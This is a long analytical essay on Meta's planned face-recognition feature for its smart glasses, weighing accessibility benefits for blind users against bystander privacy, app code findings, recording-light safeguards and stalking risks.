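Bosworth's broader answer to people who find smart glasses unsettling is that they will get used to them. *Meta Thinks 'Social Learning' Can Fix Smart Glasses' Privacy Problems* (Pero, 2026) reports a question-and-answer session with journalists in June, about two weeks before the podcast. Bosworth recalled the controversy over the first camera phones and said "there is this social learning thing that has to happen". He added that Meta tries to be forthright about what the glasses can do, so that the people around a wearer are comfortable too. In the remarks Pero quotes, he was talking about smart glasses in general and did not mention face recognition.

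Camera phones are a fair precedent, since people objected to them and most now tolerate them. But that is partly because people can usually see when someone is taking a picture, and can object. A norm against looking people up would be much harder to enforce, because a bystander can't tell whether a wearer is reading a name or just looking.

Public opinion can also settle against camera glasses, and Pero points to the public's rejection of Google Glass in 2013. Pero thinks Meta is using "social learning" to shift its own responsibilities onto everyone else. For instance, the glasses Meta had just announced came without an optional camera cover or new protection against tampering with the recording light. Meta added that protection only in July.

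### What Meta disputes and what it leaves unanswered

Meta disputes the coalition's description of the feature. The April signatories wrote about wearers profiling every person they encounter, but Bosworth says the glasses would recognise only people the wearer has met. If Meta built that version and kept to it, the coalition would have to rely on its claims about scanning without consent and about what a limited feature would lead to. But Meta has not promised to build only that version. Bosworth said that Name Tag "would be a great feature", and when WIRED asked about the apparent conflict with Meta's June denials that the feature existed, Daniels bolded and underlined the word "would". Daniels's assurance about the central database is in the present tense, so it also makes no commitment about the future.

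Meta has said almost nothing about consent. David agreed to tell someone his name, not to let a phone store his faceprint. The glasses would also scan the people standing behind him, who agreed to neither. WIRED asked Meta in June whether the feature would be opt-in and how it retained faceprints and cropped images, but the company declined to answer.

In his account, Bosworth also does not address the coalition's complaint that wearers would identify people silently. That silence is part of the appeal at a cocktail party, because the wearer hopes David won't notice that the glasses supplied his name.

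For a woman hiding from a former partner, Bosworth's version could be even worse than the one based on Facebook connections, because with that one she could at least have unfriended him.

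## What blind and low-vision people would gain

Bosworth said that blind people most often ask Meta for help knowing who is in the room. Blind people told researchers much the same thing years before anyone outside Meta had heard of Name Tag, so the evidence for this demand does not come only from a company that wants to sell glasses.

### What a blind person has to ask for

A sighted person who walks into a meeting can see within seconds who has come, where they are sitting and who is free to talk. A blind person relies mostly on voices and may not know that a friend is there if the friend stays quiet. The blind person can ask a companion or the whole room, or wait until someone comes over, so other people largely decide who talks to whom.

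*Accessing Passersby Proxemic Signals through a Head-Worn Camera* (2021) quotes blind people on what they would do with glasses that recognised faces. One wanted to greet her family and friends by name before they spoke to her. Another wanted to find a particular person in a group. A third remembered a convention of the American Council of the Blind, where rooms were full of blind people and nobody knew who else was there, and suggested that attendees could all share photographs so that their glasses would recognise the other people present.

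Meta's current glasses already help blind wearers in other ways. Donald Overton, an army veteran who lost his sight in Iraq, uses them to find his way through airports and read menus, according to Meta's *Our AI Wearables Are “Changing the Game” for Disabled People* (2026). A wearer can also say "Hey Meta, Be My Eyes" to reach a sighted volunteer, who looks through the camera and describes the scene. But the volunteer is a stranger and wouldn't recognize the wearer's friends.

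Some blind wearers have complained that the assistant in Meta's glasses won't describe people, not that it won't name them. In *Big flaw with Meta AI and the glasses*, Perez (2024) objected to Meta's "crippling attention to privacy" because the assistant would not give details such as the colour of a shirt, even for a picture Perez took in a mirror. Jonathan Mosen, who hosts a technology podcast for the National Federation of the Blind, said in late 2024 that the assistant wouldn't describe people at all, although a sighted person gets this information "simply by looking".

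Meta could provide part of what blind people want from Name Tag without recognising anybody. Software that tells a wearer "a woman in a red coat is on your left, facing you" has to detect a person, but it doesn't need a faceprint or a gallery of known faces.

### Who supports the feature

Mike Buckley, the chief executive of Be My Eyes, told the Times that face-recognising glasses are "so important and powerful for this group of humans". Mark Riccobono, president of the National Federation of the Blind, which calls itself the largest nationwide organisation of blind people, was more reserved. According to the Oman Observer reprint, he knew of no specific plan to offer the glasses to attendees at the Federation's July 2026 conference, but he would support one.

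Meta's internal document had proposed introducing the feature at such a conference before a general release, but the company had not released it when the Federation met in Austin that July. Three people familiar with the work told the Times that Zuckerberg had also supported research at Meta's AI lab into face recognition for blind people, so Meta's interest in accessibility was probably more than a launch tactic.

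Buckley has a business interest in Meta's success. In a Be My Eyes announcement, a Meta vice-president calls the company "one of our most important partners" for the glasses. Be My Eyes also agreed to supply data for training Meta's AI, after removing personal details and letting users opt out. Buckley told Mosen that most of his engineers had spent six months connecting the service to the glasses, and he acknowledged that his business coloured his view of accessible technology. But his service handles well over a million volunteer calls a year, so he should have a good idea of what blind people need help with.

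Organisations of blind people have not formally campaigned for the feature. The National Federation of the Blind (2026) passed 16 resolutions at its convention, on subjects from delivery robots to braille, and none of the titles mentions face recognition or smart glasses. In one resolution, members demanded better quality control on Facebook and complained that Meta had closed a simple mobile version that worked well with screen readers, the programs that read a screen aloud. The American Council of the Blind's *2026 Resolutions* (2026) include nothing on face recognition either. Members may be divided, or may see little point in passing resolutions about a product nobody can buy. Riccobono's brief comment is weak evidence of what blind Americans as a group think.

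### Doubts about Meta's motives

Ariana Aboulafia leads a disability rights project at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group that signed neither letter. Aboulafia (2026), in *For Meta’s Smart Glasses, Access Is An Afterthought*, accuses Meta of using accessibility as a "Trojan horse" for a tool that threatens people with and without disabilities. She accepts that some blind people find the glasses useful and some already use other apps with face recognition. But she argues that identifying people from Meta's networks would invade privacy far more than those apps do. She says companies should try to reduce the conflict between privacy and access instead of exploiting disabled people's willingness to give up privacy.

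The planned order of release fits her suspicion. Meta would have released a mass-market feature first to the customers whose use of it is hardest to criticise. But a company that sincerely wanted to help blind people might also start with them. Meta's motive helps predict what it would do next, but it doesn't change how useful the feature would be to someone who cannot see who is in the room.

Aboulafia argues more convincingly that many blind bystanders cannot see the recording light, so they are even less likely than sighted people to notice that someone is filming them. A blind person could therefore benefit from wearing the glasses but still be harmed when other people wear them.

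She also cites the American Foundation for the Blind as saying that the glasses help with accessibility "only by coincidence". The phrase comes from a product review by Steve Kelley, a vision rehabilitation therapist, which the Foundation published. Kelley means that Meta designed the glasses for social media users, which he thinks helps explain why they are cheap and stylish. He mostly likes them and does not discuss face recognition, so his review can hardly be read as a warning from blind people about Name Tag.

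### What blind participants thought of it

*Pedestrian Detection with Wearable Cameras for the Blind* (2020) describes a study in which ten blind people wore prototype glasses while sighted volunteers walked past. The software estimated each passer-by's name, gender and head position. The blind participants then rated statements, apparently on a scale from −3 (strong disagreement) to 3 (strong agreement).

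| Statement (summarised) | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| It is okay to wear the glasses in public | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| I feel comfortable using them | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Face recognition helps me start interactions with people I know | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Blind people's use of the technology in public raises privacy issues | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| Face recognition with a wearable camera is difficult | −2.0 | 1.3 |

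Sighted people were close to neutral on privacy, with a mean score of 0.2 among those who took part in person and −0.1 among those who answered online. The blind participants seem less worried, but there were only ten of them and the standard error of their score is about 0.6, so the difference could be due to chance. They also disagreed widely among themselves. They were generally willing to supply more photographs of people they knew, as long as those people agreed.

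The participants gave these opinions after a short session with a prototype. Nobody measured whether they greeted more friends in daily life. The 2021 paper appears to draw on the same ten people, so the hopes it quotes are not independent support. Those people had not had a chance to train the glasses on their own friends and family.

Aiming the camera is a practical problem. *From the Lab to People's Home* (2022) reports that head-worn cameras captured more interactions for people who had lost their sight later in life than for people born blind, who tended to turn an ear towards a sound, which can point the camera away from the person speaking. People born blind could therefore get less from face recognition. Meta's camera also sits on the left of the frame, and Kelley often lost the right-hand part of his pictures.

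People with prosopagnosia, or face blindness, see normally but struggle to recognise faces. They might benefit just as much and would have less trouble aiming the camera. But none of these studies tested them, so the results for blind participants can't show how much people with face blindness would gain.

### Friends or strangers

Almost everything the participants asked for needs only a small gallery of people they know. Mosen's comparison with sighted people supports the same limit, because a sighted person who looks at a stranger on a train learns what the stranger looks like but not their name. Equal access is therefore a strong reason to let a blind person's glasses recognise friends, but it does little to justify recognising everyone with a public Instagram account.

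One case in between is meeting a new client. A sighted traveller can look at the client's photograph beforehand and then find them in the hotel lobby. Bosworth's version would not help a blind traveller do this, because the two have never met. But much as the participant at the Council's convention suggested, the client could send a photograph for the glasses to use, so Meta would not need to make millions of other people recognisable.

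Even with a small gallery, the version that would help blind people most might scan a great many people to name very few. At Bosworth's cocktail party, a sighted wearer notices a half-familiar face and wants the name, but a blind wearer may not know that there is a face to ask about. To announce that a friend has just come in, the glasses would have to check everybody in view, and probably keep checking, which is close to super sensing. Meta could make the wearer ask "who's here?" each time, but every request would still scan the whole room.

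### Keeping it to disabled users

Meta could sell everyone the same glasses but switch on face recognition only for people who need it. Blind people would still get cheap, ordinary-looking hardware, and most wearers would not see people's names.

It is hard to know who qualifies. Mosen suggested to Buckley that a linked Be My Eyes account is a clear sign of blindness, and Buckley replied that his engineers had just been discussing this. But Mosen and Buckley were talking about longer descriptions, and sighted people have little reason to pretend to be blind to get those. They would have far more reason to if the glasses could name people. Mosen also suggested checking whether the phone is running a screen reader, which would be even easier to fake because anyone can turn one on.

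Requiring a certificate from a doctor or a blindness agency would keep out most casual users. Blind people would then have to prove their disability to Meta in order to recognize faces, which sighted people can do unaided, and Meta would need other tests for people with face blindness or brain injuries. Some approved users would lend their glasses or sell their accounts. Even so, far fewer people could use the feature than under a general release.

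Meta has shown little interest in limiting face recognition to blind and low-vision people. It planned to offer the feature first to attendees of a conference for the blind and then to the general public, and Andrew Bosworth, its chief technology officer, wants the feature for himself.

### What the coalition's demand would cost

If Meta agreed to put no face recognition in any wearable, blind people would keep everything the glasses do for them today, such as reading menus and calling volunteers. Meta could still improve the descriptions of people. But blind people would lose the prospect of inexpensive glasses that also tell them which friends are nearby.

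Other companies could still provide face recognition for blind people. OrCam has a device, and Agiga built the EchoVision glasses for blind users. The glasses' makers discussed face recognition on Double Tap's *Agiga EchoVision Experiences, Sunglasses & “Confiscated Eyes”*. But Kelley found Meta's glasses, which start at $299, reasonably priced compared with those designed for people with impaired vision. If Meta met the demand, the loss would fall mostly on blind people who can't afford specialist equipment.

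The signatories do not respond to this objection in either letter, and Crockford does not mention blind people in the accompanying essay. Judging by their names, none of the signatories specifically represents blind people, although the Consumer Federation of America (2026) lists one disability group, the Autistic Women & Nonbinary Network, among the March signatories.

Crockford describes a rule that might leave room for a compromise. According to the essay, the Massachusetts bill would stop Meta from identifying people through the glasses "unless they explicitly requested the company to do so". If "they" means the people in view, a man could ask Meta to let his blind sister's glasses recognise him. The April coalition's first demand would rule out even that. The signatories could object that the glasses would scan everyone else while looking for him, but they would then have to explain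 why sparing those people a brief scan, with no name attached, matters more than the sister's independence.

How much a blind wearer would gain depends on how much names add to a good description, which researchers could measure. They could lend glasses to a few hundred blind people, including some born blind, for several months. In some weeks the glasses would only describe people, and in others they would also name consenting friends. The researchers would need to record how often wearers started conversations, how often the glasses failed to recognize a friend, how many friends refused to take part, and whether wearers still used the names once the novelty had worn off. A survey of OrCam owners would be quicker and cheaper. If most of them stored a few faces and then stopped using the feature, Buckley is probably overestimating its value. Regular use after several years would be better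 evidence for his view than anything Meta has published.

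## Could design limits protect bystanders?

The April signatories believe no safeguard could make Name Tag acceptable, while Bosworth defends it mostly by citing safeguards. Neither side has a finished product to examine, but from January to June 2026 Meta sent parts of an unfinished one to millions of phones. That code is better evidence of what Meta was building than anyone's description of it.

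### What the app would have done

WIRED found the code in the companion app, which had more than 50 million downloads. Meta had added the core components by January and more in later updates, but it never switched the feature on for users. EFF security researcher Cooper Quintin and Buchodi each reproduced key parts of the analysis. Quintin told WIRED that the feature "seems nearly ready to go".

Meta had sent three AI models to the phones from its servers. One finds the faces in a picture from the glasses, one crops them, and one turns each crop into a faceprint. The app would then have compared the faceprint with a gallery on the phone. Meta had configured this gallery to receive updates from the company. If the app found a match, it would have alerted the wearer. Otherwise, it would have saved the cropped picture and the faceprint in a folder marked "pending".

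For bystanders, that folder is the most important part of the code. Name Tag could delete a stranger's faceprint as soon as it ruled out a match, but this app would have kept it. If a wearer's glasses caught 300 new faces a day, the phone would collect about 110,000 faceprints in a year. At 8 kilobytes each, they would take up less than a gigabyte, though the pictures would need more, so Meta would have little need to delete the faceprints to save space. It may still have planned to delete them after an hour or a week. Meta declined to tell WIRED how long the app would keep the data or whether any of it would go to Meta's servers.

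The app could also match a saved faceprint to a name later. If the glasses captured a woman's face on a train in June and she was added to the gallery in August, the app could search the pending folder, find her, and tell the wearer that they had shared a carriage. WIRED reports only that the app would have kept unrecognised faces for future processing, which could mean this or something milder, such as showing wearers the faces of people they had talked to that day and asking for their names.

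Nobody has publicly shown the whole process working, from the camera in the glasses to the alert. Buchodi describes feeding a test photograph to the app by hand. EFF writes that a researcher, presumably Buchodi, added a face to the app's gallery and that the glasses then detected the face when it came into view, but Buchodi's first-hand account is safer to rely on. EFF also calls the code "active", which probably means that it would run if somebody triggered it.

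### Whose faces the gallery would hold

An app can contain everything it needs to search a gallery of faces without showing whose faces will be in it. WIRED could not tell whom Meta would include, how the profiles would be created, or how many people the glasses might eventually name. Meta would not say whether it had already built the gallery.

According to WIRED's *Meta Tapped a Pentagon Supplier to Prototype Face Recognition for Its Glasses*, a test version of the app used software from Rank One Computing, a Denver company that sells face recognition mainly to government clients. The software licence, which WIRED obtained, gives one clue about the size of the face database. It allows up to 10 million face templates, the industry's term for faceprints.

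Ten million is far more people than anyone has met, so Meta was at least testing software that could go well beyond a wearer's acquaintances. The number is weak evidence of anything more, because software companies often sell licences in standard sizes and a customer may never come near the limit.

The phone's storage sets a looser limit. Ten million faceprints of the size Meta's own software produces would fill about 80 gigabytes, and a hundred million would fill 800, which is more than most phones can hold. Engineers could compress them, but a gallery of every public Instagram account would be much easier to run from Meta's servers. If Meta did all the matching on phones, it would probably have to select whom to include. Selecting people by location would not protect strangers much, since a gallery of one million could cover most of the public accounts in a large city.

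### How the code compares with Bosworth's description

Bosworth described his version of Name Tag in July, a month after Meta deleted nearly all of this code. His version and the one in the code do the matching in the same place but differ, or may differ, in most other ways.

| Point | App code, to June 2026 | Bosworth, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the gallery is | On the phone | Encrypted on the wearer's device |
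| Who is in it | Unknown | People the wearer has met in person |
| How faces get in | Unknown, but Meta could send updates | Through introductions or the wearer's command |
| What the wearer gets | An alert, and apparently a link to a profile | A name, and ideally some context |
| Faces without a match | Saved as "pending" | Not mentioned |

The best evidence for Bosworth's account is text in the May version of the app, which called the feature "Connections" and invited users to "remember the people you met". Meta wrote this text before WIRED exposed the code, so he did not invent the modest description of the feature afterwards to calm critics. The name is more ambiguous than the invitation, because it could also refer to the people a wearer is linked to on Facebook or Instagram.

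It is less clear why a gallery that wearers build for themselves would need updates from Meta, though there are innocent reasons. A wearer who buys a new phone would want the old gallery restored. After Meta improved its neural network, it would have to replace the stored faceprints, because faceprints from different networks generally can't be compared. Meta may also have meant to send each phone the faceprints of the wearer's Facebook friends, one of the designs the Times reported. If the updates were backups, the gallery would pass through Meta's servers, and Bosworth's phrase "encrypted locally to your device" would be reassuring only if Meta had no key to the copy.

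After the deletion, WIRED still found a dead link in the app that would have opened a recognised person's profile. That profile could be a page of notes the wearer had typed in ("David, plumber, two children"), which would add nothing to what the wearer already knew. It could also be David's Instagram account, where the wearer could learn a good deal that David had never mentioned.

The pending folder is harder to reconcile with Bosworth's account. His design would need some temporary storage, since the app would have to keep David's face until the wearer supplied a name. But as WIRED describes the folder, the app would have saved every face it failed to recognise, including those of people who had never spoken to the wearer.

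Meta may have changed the design since June, or stopped work on it. In September, Alex Himel, Meta's vice-president in charge of wearables, said of face recognition, "that's not something we're looking to do right now" (Capelouto, 2026, *Meta disables cameras on thousands of tampered smart glasses*).

### Whether wearers could identify "anyone they see"

The coalition also described a feature that nobody had reported. The ACLU of Massachusetts says on its campaign page that a wearer could covertly identify and pull up personal information about "anyone they see", and the April signatories make much the same claim. Two months earlier, the Times's sources had said that Name Tag would not identify everyone a wearer sees, and outlets such as MacRumors, in *Meta Plans 'Name Tag' Facial Recognition for Ray-Ban Smart Glasses* (2026), had repeated this.

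The claim is false for a gallery of Facebook friends and for Bosworth's gallery of people the wearer has met. It is exaggerated for a gallery of public Instagram accounts, though it might be close to true in a lecture hall full of students.

The March signatories made a stronger argument when they wrote, in the letter from the Consumer Federation of America, that the feature would harm the public "regardless of whether they use Meta products". Whether or not one calls it harm, the glasses would have to scan people who had never opened a Meta account, and the code WIRED found would have stored the results. Neither coalition knew about the pending folder when it wrote. In April, they could have accurately said that the glasses would scan anyone in view and that Meta had not said whom the glasses would name, and that claim would be even stronger now.

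### Limiting the gallery

Of the available safeguards, a small gallery would protect strangers the most. The glasses can't identify someone who isn't in the gallery, however good the software is, though they could mistake her for someone who is.

The limit has to work against the wearer as well as against Meta. Buchodi added a face to the app's index without the person introducing themselves to anyone, which is unsurprising because the researcher had full control of a test phone. In a finished product, Meta could make the index much harder to edit. It could also use liveness detection, which the Rank One licence covered, to check whether a camera is pointed at a real person or at a photograph or mask. That could stop a wearer from adding someone from a picture, but not from adding a real person across the room. To prevent that, Meta would need the other person to do something, such as approve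 a request on their own phone.

Meta could also enlarge the gallery later without selling anyone new glasses, and the code already had a channel for updates. EFF draws a comparison with Amazon's Ring doorbells. Amazon promoted a feature for finding lost dogs and faced a backlash when people realised that it could one day become a tool for mass biometric surveillance. The comparison fairly illustrates why people distrust a limit that the company can change, but the public reacted to Ring while the wider use was still hypothetical. Bystanders would need to know that Meta had changed the gallery before they could react in the same way, and they cannot see the gallery on a stranger's phone.

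### Asking permission

Opt-in could require consent from the wearer, from the people the glasses would name, or from everyone in view. The wearer's consent does nothing for bystanders, and getting consent from everyone in view is impossible in a public place, as the April signatories point out. But requiring consent from the people the glasses would name looks feasible.

At the party where David introduces himself, the app could send a request to his phone, and the glasses would store his face only if he accepted. He could later withdraw permission from one wearer while keeping it for others. This would close the loophole affecting people across the room and let a woman remove herself from a former partner's glasses. It would also be somewhat awkward, because the wearer would have to ask a new acquaintance for permission to store their face, and many people would refuse or ignore the request.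 Bosworth has not proposed this kind of design, and in his version David supplies a name and the wearer decides the rest.

An opt-out would be worse because it requires action from people who may never have heard of Name Tag. People without a Meta account also have no settings page where they could refuse. To recognize and exclude those who opted out, Meta would need their faceprints.

Matching on the phone makes an opt-out register even harder to run. To check every passer-by against it, the app would need either a copy of the register on the phone or a connection to Meta's servers. If the register were on the phone, Meta would be putting the faceprints of people in hiding on millions of strangers' phones, and someone with a photograph of a missing woman might be able to test whether she was on the list. If the app used Meta's servers, the faceprints of passers-by would leave the phone,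 breaking the promise of local storage. Meta could avoid most of this by checking the register only when a wearer tried to add somebody new. That would be a sensible rule, but the app would already have scanned the person who didn't want to be scanned.

### Keeping the data on the phone

Local storage keeps Meta from searching every wearer's gallery at once. It also lets outsiders check the system, a benefit Meta doesn't advertise. WIRED, Quintin and Buchodi could inspect the software because Meta had put it on people's phones. If Meta had done the matching on its own servers, they would have found little more than an app that uploads pictures, and nobody would have learned about the pending folder.

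A design that hides a wearer's face searches from Meta also prevents the company from noticing that someone has looked up the same woman forty times in a week. A company that runs face search on its servers can keep logs, limit the number of searches and suspend accounts. Meta could build some limits into the app, but enforcing them would depend on the phone of the person being restricted.

The faceprints could also stay on the phone while the results left it. Name Tag, as the Times described it, would give wearers information through Meta's AI assistant. Meta's *Privacy, built in every pair* says that when a wearer of the current glasses asks the assistant about something in view, the software automatically blurs any faces in the picture. Name Tag would have to identify people before that blurring. Meta could then blur the picture and send the assistant only the words "David is here". No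 faceprint would have left the phone, but Meta's servers would have a record of where David was, and possibly of whom he was with. Bosworth's assurance about faces "encrypted locally" does not cover that record.

The most useful change would be to delete unmatched faceprints as soon as the comparison ends. A stranger's face would then be processed for a fraction of a second, with no picture or faceprint kept. The April coalition could still object that nobody had agreed to the comparison. But a comparison that leaves no record and reveals nothing to anyone is a small wrong compared with being followed home, so the claim that no design change could help seems overstated on this point. Bystanders would still have to trust Meta, or someone else, to confirm the deletion.

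### The recording light

The recording light is the only safeguard that bystanders can see. Meta calls it "a light you can't miss" and says it did significant testing to make the light visible during the day, but gives no results. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, critics have replied that some people don't know what the blinking means or can't see it well in daylight. PPC Land reports that the supporting material for a state bill against disabling such lights also describes them as subtle and easily overlooked.

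Some wearers have disabled the recording light. In February, *Meta will ruin its smart glasses by being Meta* cited a report of a $60 modification that does this. The column also described a pair belonging to the columnist's spouse that still recorded video after its light stopped working. This is a single anecdote, but it means that a dark light is not always a sign of a dishonest wearer.

The July update shuts off the camera when the glasses detect tampering. Meta also said it was removing Facebook Marketplace listings from people who offered to disable the glasses' lights. At the end of August, it extended the tampering check so that the glasses monitor the light throughout a recording as well as at the start.

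By September Meta had disabled the cameras on thousands of wearers' glasses. Himel told Capelouto that people had tampered with fewer than one in a thousand of the glasses sold. For the 7 million pairs sold in 2025 alone, that would mean fewer than 7,000. However, the estimate can include only the tampering Meta knows about. Himel called the contest between Meta and the people who tamper with its glasses "a little bit of a cat and mouse game" and didn't expect it to end.

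Kuo (2026), in *Meta Moved Its Capture LED Check From the Start of a Recording*, points out that the glasses check their own capture LED while in the hands of the person with a motive to defeat the check. Kuo also cites an August report of a two-dollar workaround that the glasses failed to detect. Meta has not published how the detection works or how often the glasses run the check, so outsiders can't judge how much a determined wearer could still record.

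Apple has described a more robust approach in a patent application. According to Kuo, a protected chip would play a sound when the camera was in use, and a separate protected microphone would confirm that the sound had played. Apple has not released such a product. Meta has rejected a shutter sound for its own glasses, arguing that one loud enough for bystanders to hear would be impractical.

The light on Meta's glasses signals photos and videos saved to the wearer's gallery. It may have no bearing on Name Tag, because a face lookup need not save a picture. In May 2025 UploadVR wrote that the Ray-Ban Metas then on sale always lit up when the camera was in use, including for Meta AI. However, Meta says in its white paper on bystanders that the light can stay off for AI features, and nobody has reported which rule Name Tag would follow. Meta has also started a campaign to teach the public about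 the light, which could make matters worse. A billboard in Los Angeles reads, in part, "The light lets everyone around you know when you do." People who learn this will reasonably assume that the glasses are doing nothing when the light is off. If Name Tag then ran with the light off, they would be less wary than people who had never seen the billboard.

The same problem would arise if Meta left the light off during super sensing. Its executives have discussed doing so but have not decided. Mark McCreary, a lawyer at Fox Rothschild, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the tamper protection was a positive step but seemed at odds with the reported prototype. He thought a cynic might call it a distraction.

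Meta could partly fix this by giving face lookups their own signal, perhaps in a different colour. Bystanders would then know that a lookup was happening, but only as the glasses scanned them, and in a crowd they could not tell whose name the wearer was reading. If a blind wearer's glasses kept checking the room for friends, the signal would be on all the time, and Meta expects people to stop noticing a signal that is always on.

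### Whether people notice

The light on Meta's glasses can protect bystanders only if they see it, know what it means and can respond. There seems to be no public study of how often any of this happens, even though Meta relies heavily on the light and Meta's critics confidently dismiss it.

The nearest research, a study described by Fortune (2026), examines "ambient capture", which the researchers define as recording people in everyday surroundings without their realising that a camera is pointed at them. They found that the severity of the harassment was related to how covert the device appeared to be. "We should all be very concerned," Milica Stilinovic, one of the researchers, told Fortune. The finding is a reason to worry about cameras that look like ordinary glasses. But the study by definition covers only recordings that went unnoticed, so it can't be used to estimate what share of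 recordings go unnoticed. The relationship also doesn't prove that covert devices make people behave worse, because someone planning serious harassment has more reason to choose one.

Researchers could easily test whether bystanders notice and understand the recording light. They could put people in a waiting room with someone whose glasses were recording, then ask whether anyone had been filming and how they knew. With 400 participants, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. They should run the test in sunlight as well as indoors, and include people who have and haven't seen Meta's campaign. If nine in ten participants noticed the light and understood it, critics would have to stop calling it useless. I would be surprised by a result that high, since most people in a waiting room are looking at their phones.

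Some people have stopped relying on the light. Yves Jeanrenaud, a professor, built a free app called Nearby Glasses that alerts people when Meta's glasses are close by. It protects only those who install it, and it can't detect whether the wearer is identifying faces or listening to music. As the glasses become common, the app will presumably go off so often in cities that its alerts will be of little use.

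Ars Technica's *As demand for Meta AI glasses explodes* (2026) mentions bans on the glasses at schools, courts, restaurants and entertainment venues, and at the hacker conference DEF CON, which reportedly told attendees with prescription pairs to bring other eyewear. New York's court system has banned camera glasses from more than 1,240 courthouses. A ban doesn't depend on the recording light working, and it covers every feature of the glasses, including Name Tag. But staff at the door have to recognise the glasses, and a venue can't ban them from the pavement outside.

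### What the Harvard demonstration implies

In 2024, Harvard students used Ray-Ban Metas and PimEyes to identify strangers, and said that they had identified dozens of people without those people's knowledge. This is the best-known test of what bystanders notice, though the students did not design it as one. Their tool, I-XRAY, also gathered information about each person from around the web, including a home address and phone number, according to 404 Media.

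Meta pointed out that PimEyes works with any camera and, according to MacRumors, stressed that the glasses have a light. That answer is hard to reconcile with the students' account. Either the light was off while the students identified people, or it was on and did not alert those people to what was happening. Even a bystander who noticed the light would have learned only that a camera was in use, not that the wearer was finding out where they lived.

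The two students' demonstration showed that, with the right outside tools, a wearer of today's glasses can already identify a stranger in view. Bosworth's version of Name Tag, which would name only people the wearer had met, would leave that stranger hardly any worse off, provided the app did not keep the stranger's face. This is a good argument for his version, and a better one than Meta's general remark that similar products exist. It does not support the version that uses public accounts, which would build the students' kind of identification into the glasses as a standard function.

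Every safeguard discussed so far would restrict Meta's software, but I-XRAY did not use Meta's software to identify anyone. The coalition can therefore argue that even perfect limits on Name Tag would not stop tools like I-XRAY, and that if the feature made the glasses more popular, there would be more cameras at eye level to misuse. But dropping Name Tag would not stop such tools either. That would require restrictions on services like PimEyes, or on what other software can do with pictures from the glasses, and the first of the coalition's six demands covers neither.

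### What would settle it

Much of this disagreement is about facts Meta already knows or design choices it could make now. The company could publish a design that states whose faces can be in the gallery and who adds them, what happens to a face without a match, what information leaves the phone, and what a bystander would see or hear. It would not have to reveal any code. Security researchers could then compare the design with the April signatories' fears, and might find that some no longer applied.

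Even if Meta published a design, someone outside the company would need to test whether the glasses followed it. Auditors could enrol ten volunteers in a gallery and have them walk past the glasses along with ninety people who were not enrolled. They would then search the phone's storage and record everything the phone sent to Meta. If the design worked, they would find no trace of the ninety. They should also try to enrol people who had not agreed, since a determined wearer would try to do the same.

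If the auditors found no problems, the test would show that design can do something for strangers, although it would not persuade someone who objects to the scan itself. If they found the ninety faces in a folder, or managed to enrol somebody from across the room, Bosworth's description would be wrong on the most important points. Either result would apply to only one version of the app. Meta added the face recognition code through routine updates and removed it in another, so the auditors would have to repeat the test whenever the company changed the software.

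## Would it make stalking and abuse easier?

An audit of the software could show whose faces the glasses can identify, but not what wearers would do with the names. The signatories of the April letter, which the ACLU of Massachusetts published, call it "inevitable" that the technology will worsen abuse, harassment and stalking, and say these harms are not hypothetical.

These harms are hypothetical for now because Meta hasn't released the feature. The forecast therefore has to rest on evidence of men filming women with smart glasses, abusers misusing other devices, and stalkers adopting Bluetooth trackers. There is a good deal of this evidence, though the signatories cite only part of it and misreport one important figure.

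### Covert filming

Most of what the signatories cite on women and girls concerns cameras rather than face recognition. To show that teenage girls are frightened of classmates who wear Meta glasses, they cite an August 2025 Washington Post article by Tatum Hunter, whose headline is about young people pushing back against glasses that record in public. Later reports suggest that the girls had reason to be afraid. Digital Trends describes a review of TikTok and Instagram posts in which boys at American middle and high schools secretly filmed classmates and staff, overwhelmingly targeting girls. One boy with more than 64,000 followers posted clips of distressed girls begging him to stop. Polk County in Florida has banned the glasses during school, according to ChannelNews' *Meta Smart Glasses Spark School Bullying and Privacy Concerns*.

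Face recognition would add little for these boys, who mostly know their classmates' names already, or for a violent parent whom a court has barred from seeing a child. The letter warns that abusers could use the glasses to identify and track children. This is most plausible when the abuser is a stranger, and the signatories cite nothing to support the warning.

The signatories cite a February 2026 CNN report as evidence of covert filming of women. For *So-called ‘manfluencers’ are filming themselves trying to pick up women*, Tanno and Scatola interviewed women whom men had secretly recorded while chatting them up. One, known online as Manic Muse, gave her number to a man in a Texas grocery store and later asked him not to post footage of her. He posted it anyway, and the video passed 23 million views. None of the women had noticed a flashing light. The signatories say the reporting was about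 Meta's glasses, but the article mostly refers to smart glasses in general, and Manic Muse only suspected that the man's pair was made by Meta. Still, Meta told CNN it was aware of "small numbers of users who choose to misuse our products".

Researchers at the University of Sydney collected 350 Instagram videos posted between September 2023 and March 2026, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Show How Meta's 'Pervert Glasses' Are Used to Harass Women*. They searched for hashtags and keywords that pick-up artists use, and kept videos of unsolicited approaches to women, including some that may have been staged. The university's *Smart glasses pose new harassment risks, new research suggests* (2026) gives early results. In a subset of covert videos shot from the wearer's point of view, the researchers classed about 60% of the interactions as potential harassment. In about 43% of the videos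 they analysed, women also faced abusive comments, some of which revealed personal details.

These percentages describe what pick-up artists choose to post. They don't measure how many wearers harass women, because the researchers didn't look for people who use the glasses in ordinary ways, such as filming a child's football match.

The comments are relevant to Name Tag because viewers already recognize people from their faces, though more slowly than software would. A woman named Toluwa told CNN that a stranger approached her in a Washington market, showed her a video that a man had posted of her, and asked if she was the person in it. 404 Media recounts a BBC report about a woman whose phone number appeared with her video. Callers harassed her for weeks, and men came to her workplace repeating lines from the clip. If glasses could name strangers, a man could identify a woman without viewers'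 help.

A man could also use the glasses to identify a woman after she had turned him down. The men in these videos typically want a phone number or an Instagram handle, and a woman who is uncomfortable can refuse. Refusing would protect her much less if the glasses showed him her Instagram account.

### What domestic abuse charities report

The April signatories say advocates have warned that "such technology is often used to perpetuate abuse and harassment". They cite a February 2026 article in The Independent, *Meta’s plans for AI facial recognition smart glasses*, in which Emma Pickering, who leads the technology abuse team at the British charity Refuge, says instant identification "could place survivors in harm's way" by helping abusers locate and track them. That was a forecast about Name Tag, but she also said that abusers already misuse smart accessories, so the signatories seem to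 have combined the two statements.

Refuge's technology abuse team received 829 referrals in 2025, up 62% from 512 in 2024. NO MORE's *Lessons from the Frontline* reports a more recent rise of 78% between the financial years 2024/25 and 2025/26. Both figures cover every kind of technology abuse referred to one team at one charity, and some of the rise could come from survivors and caseworkers getting better at recognising the problem. Refuge says abusers have used smart glasses to record survivors secretly, but it doesn't say how often.

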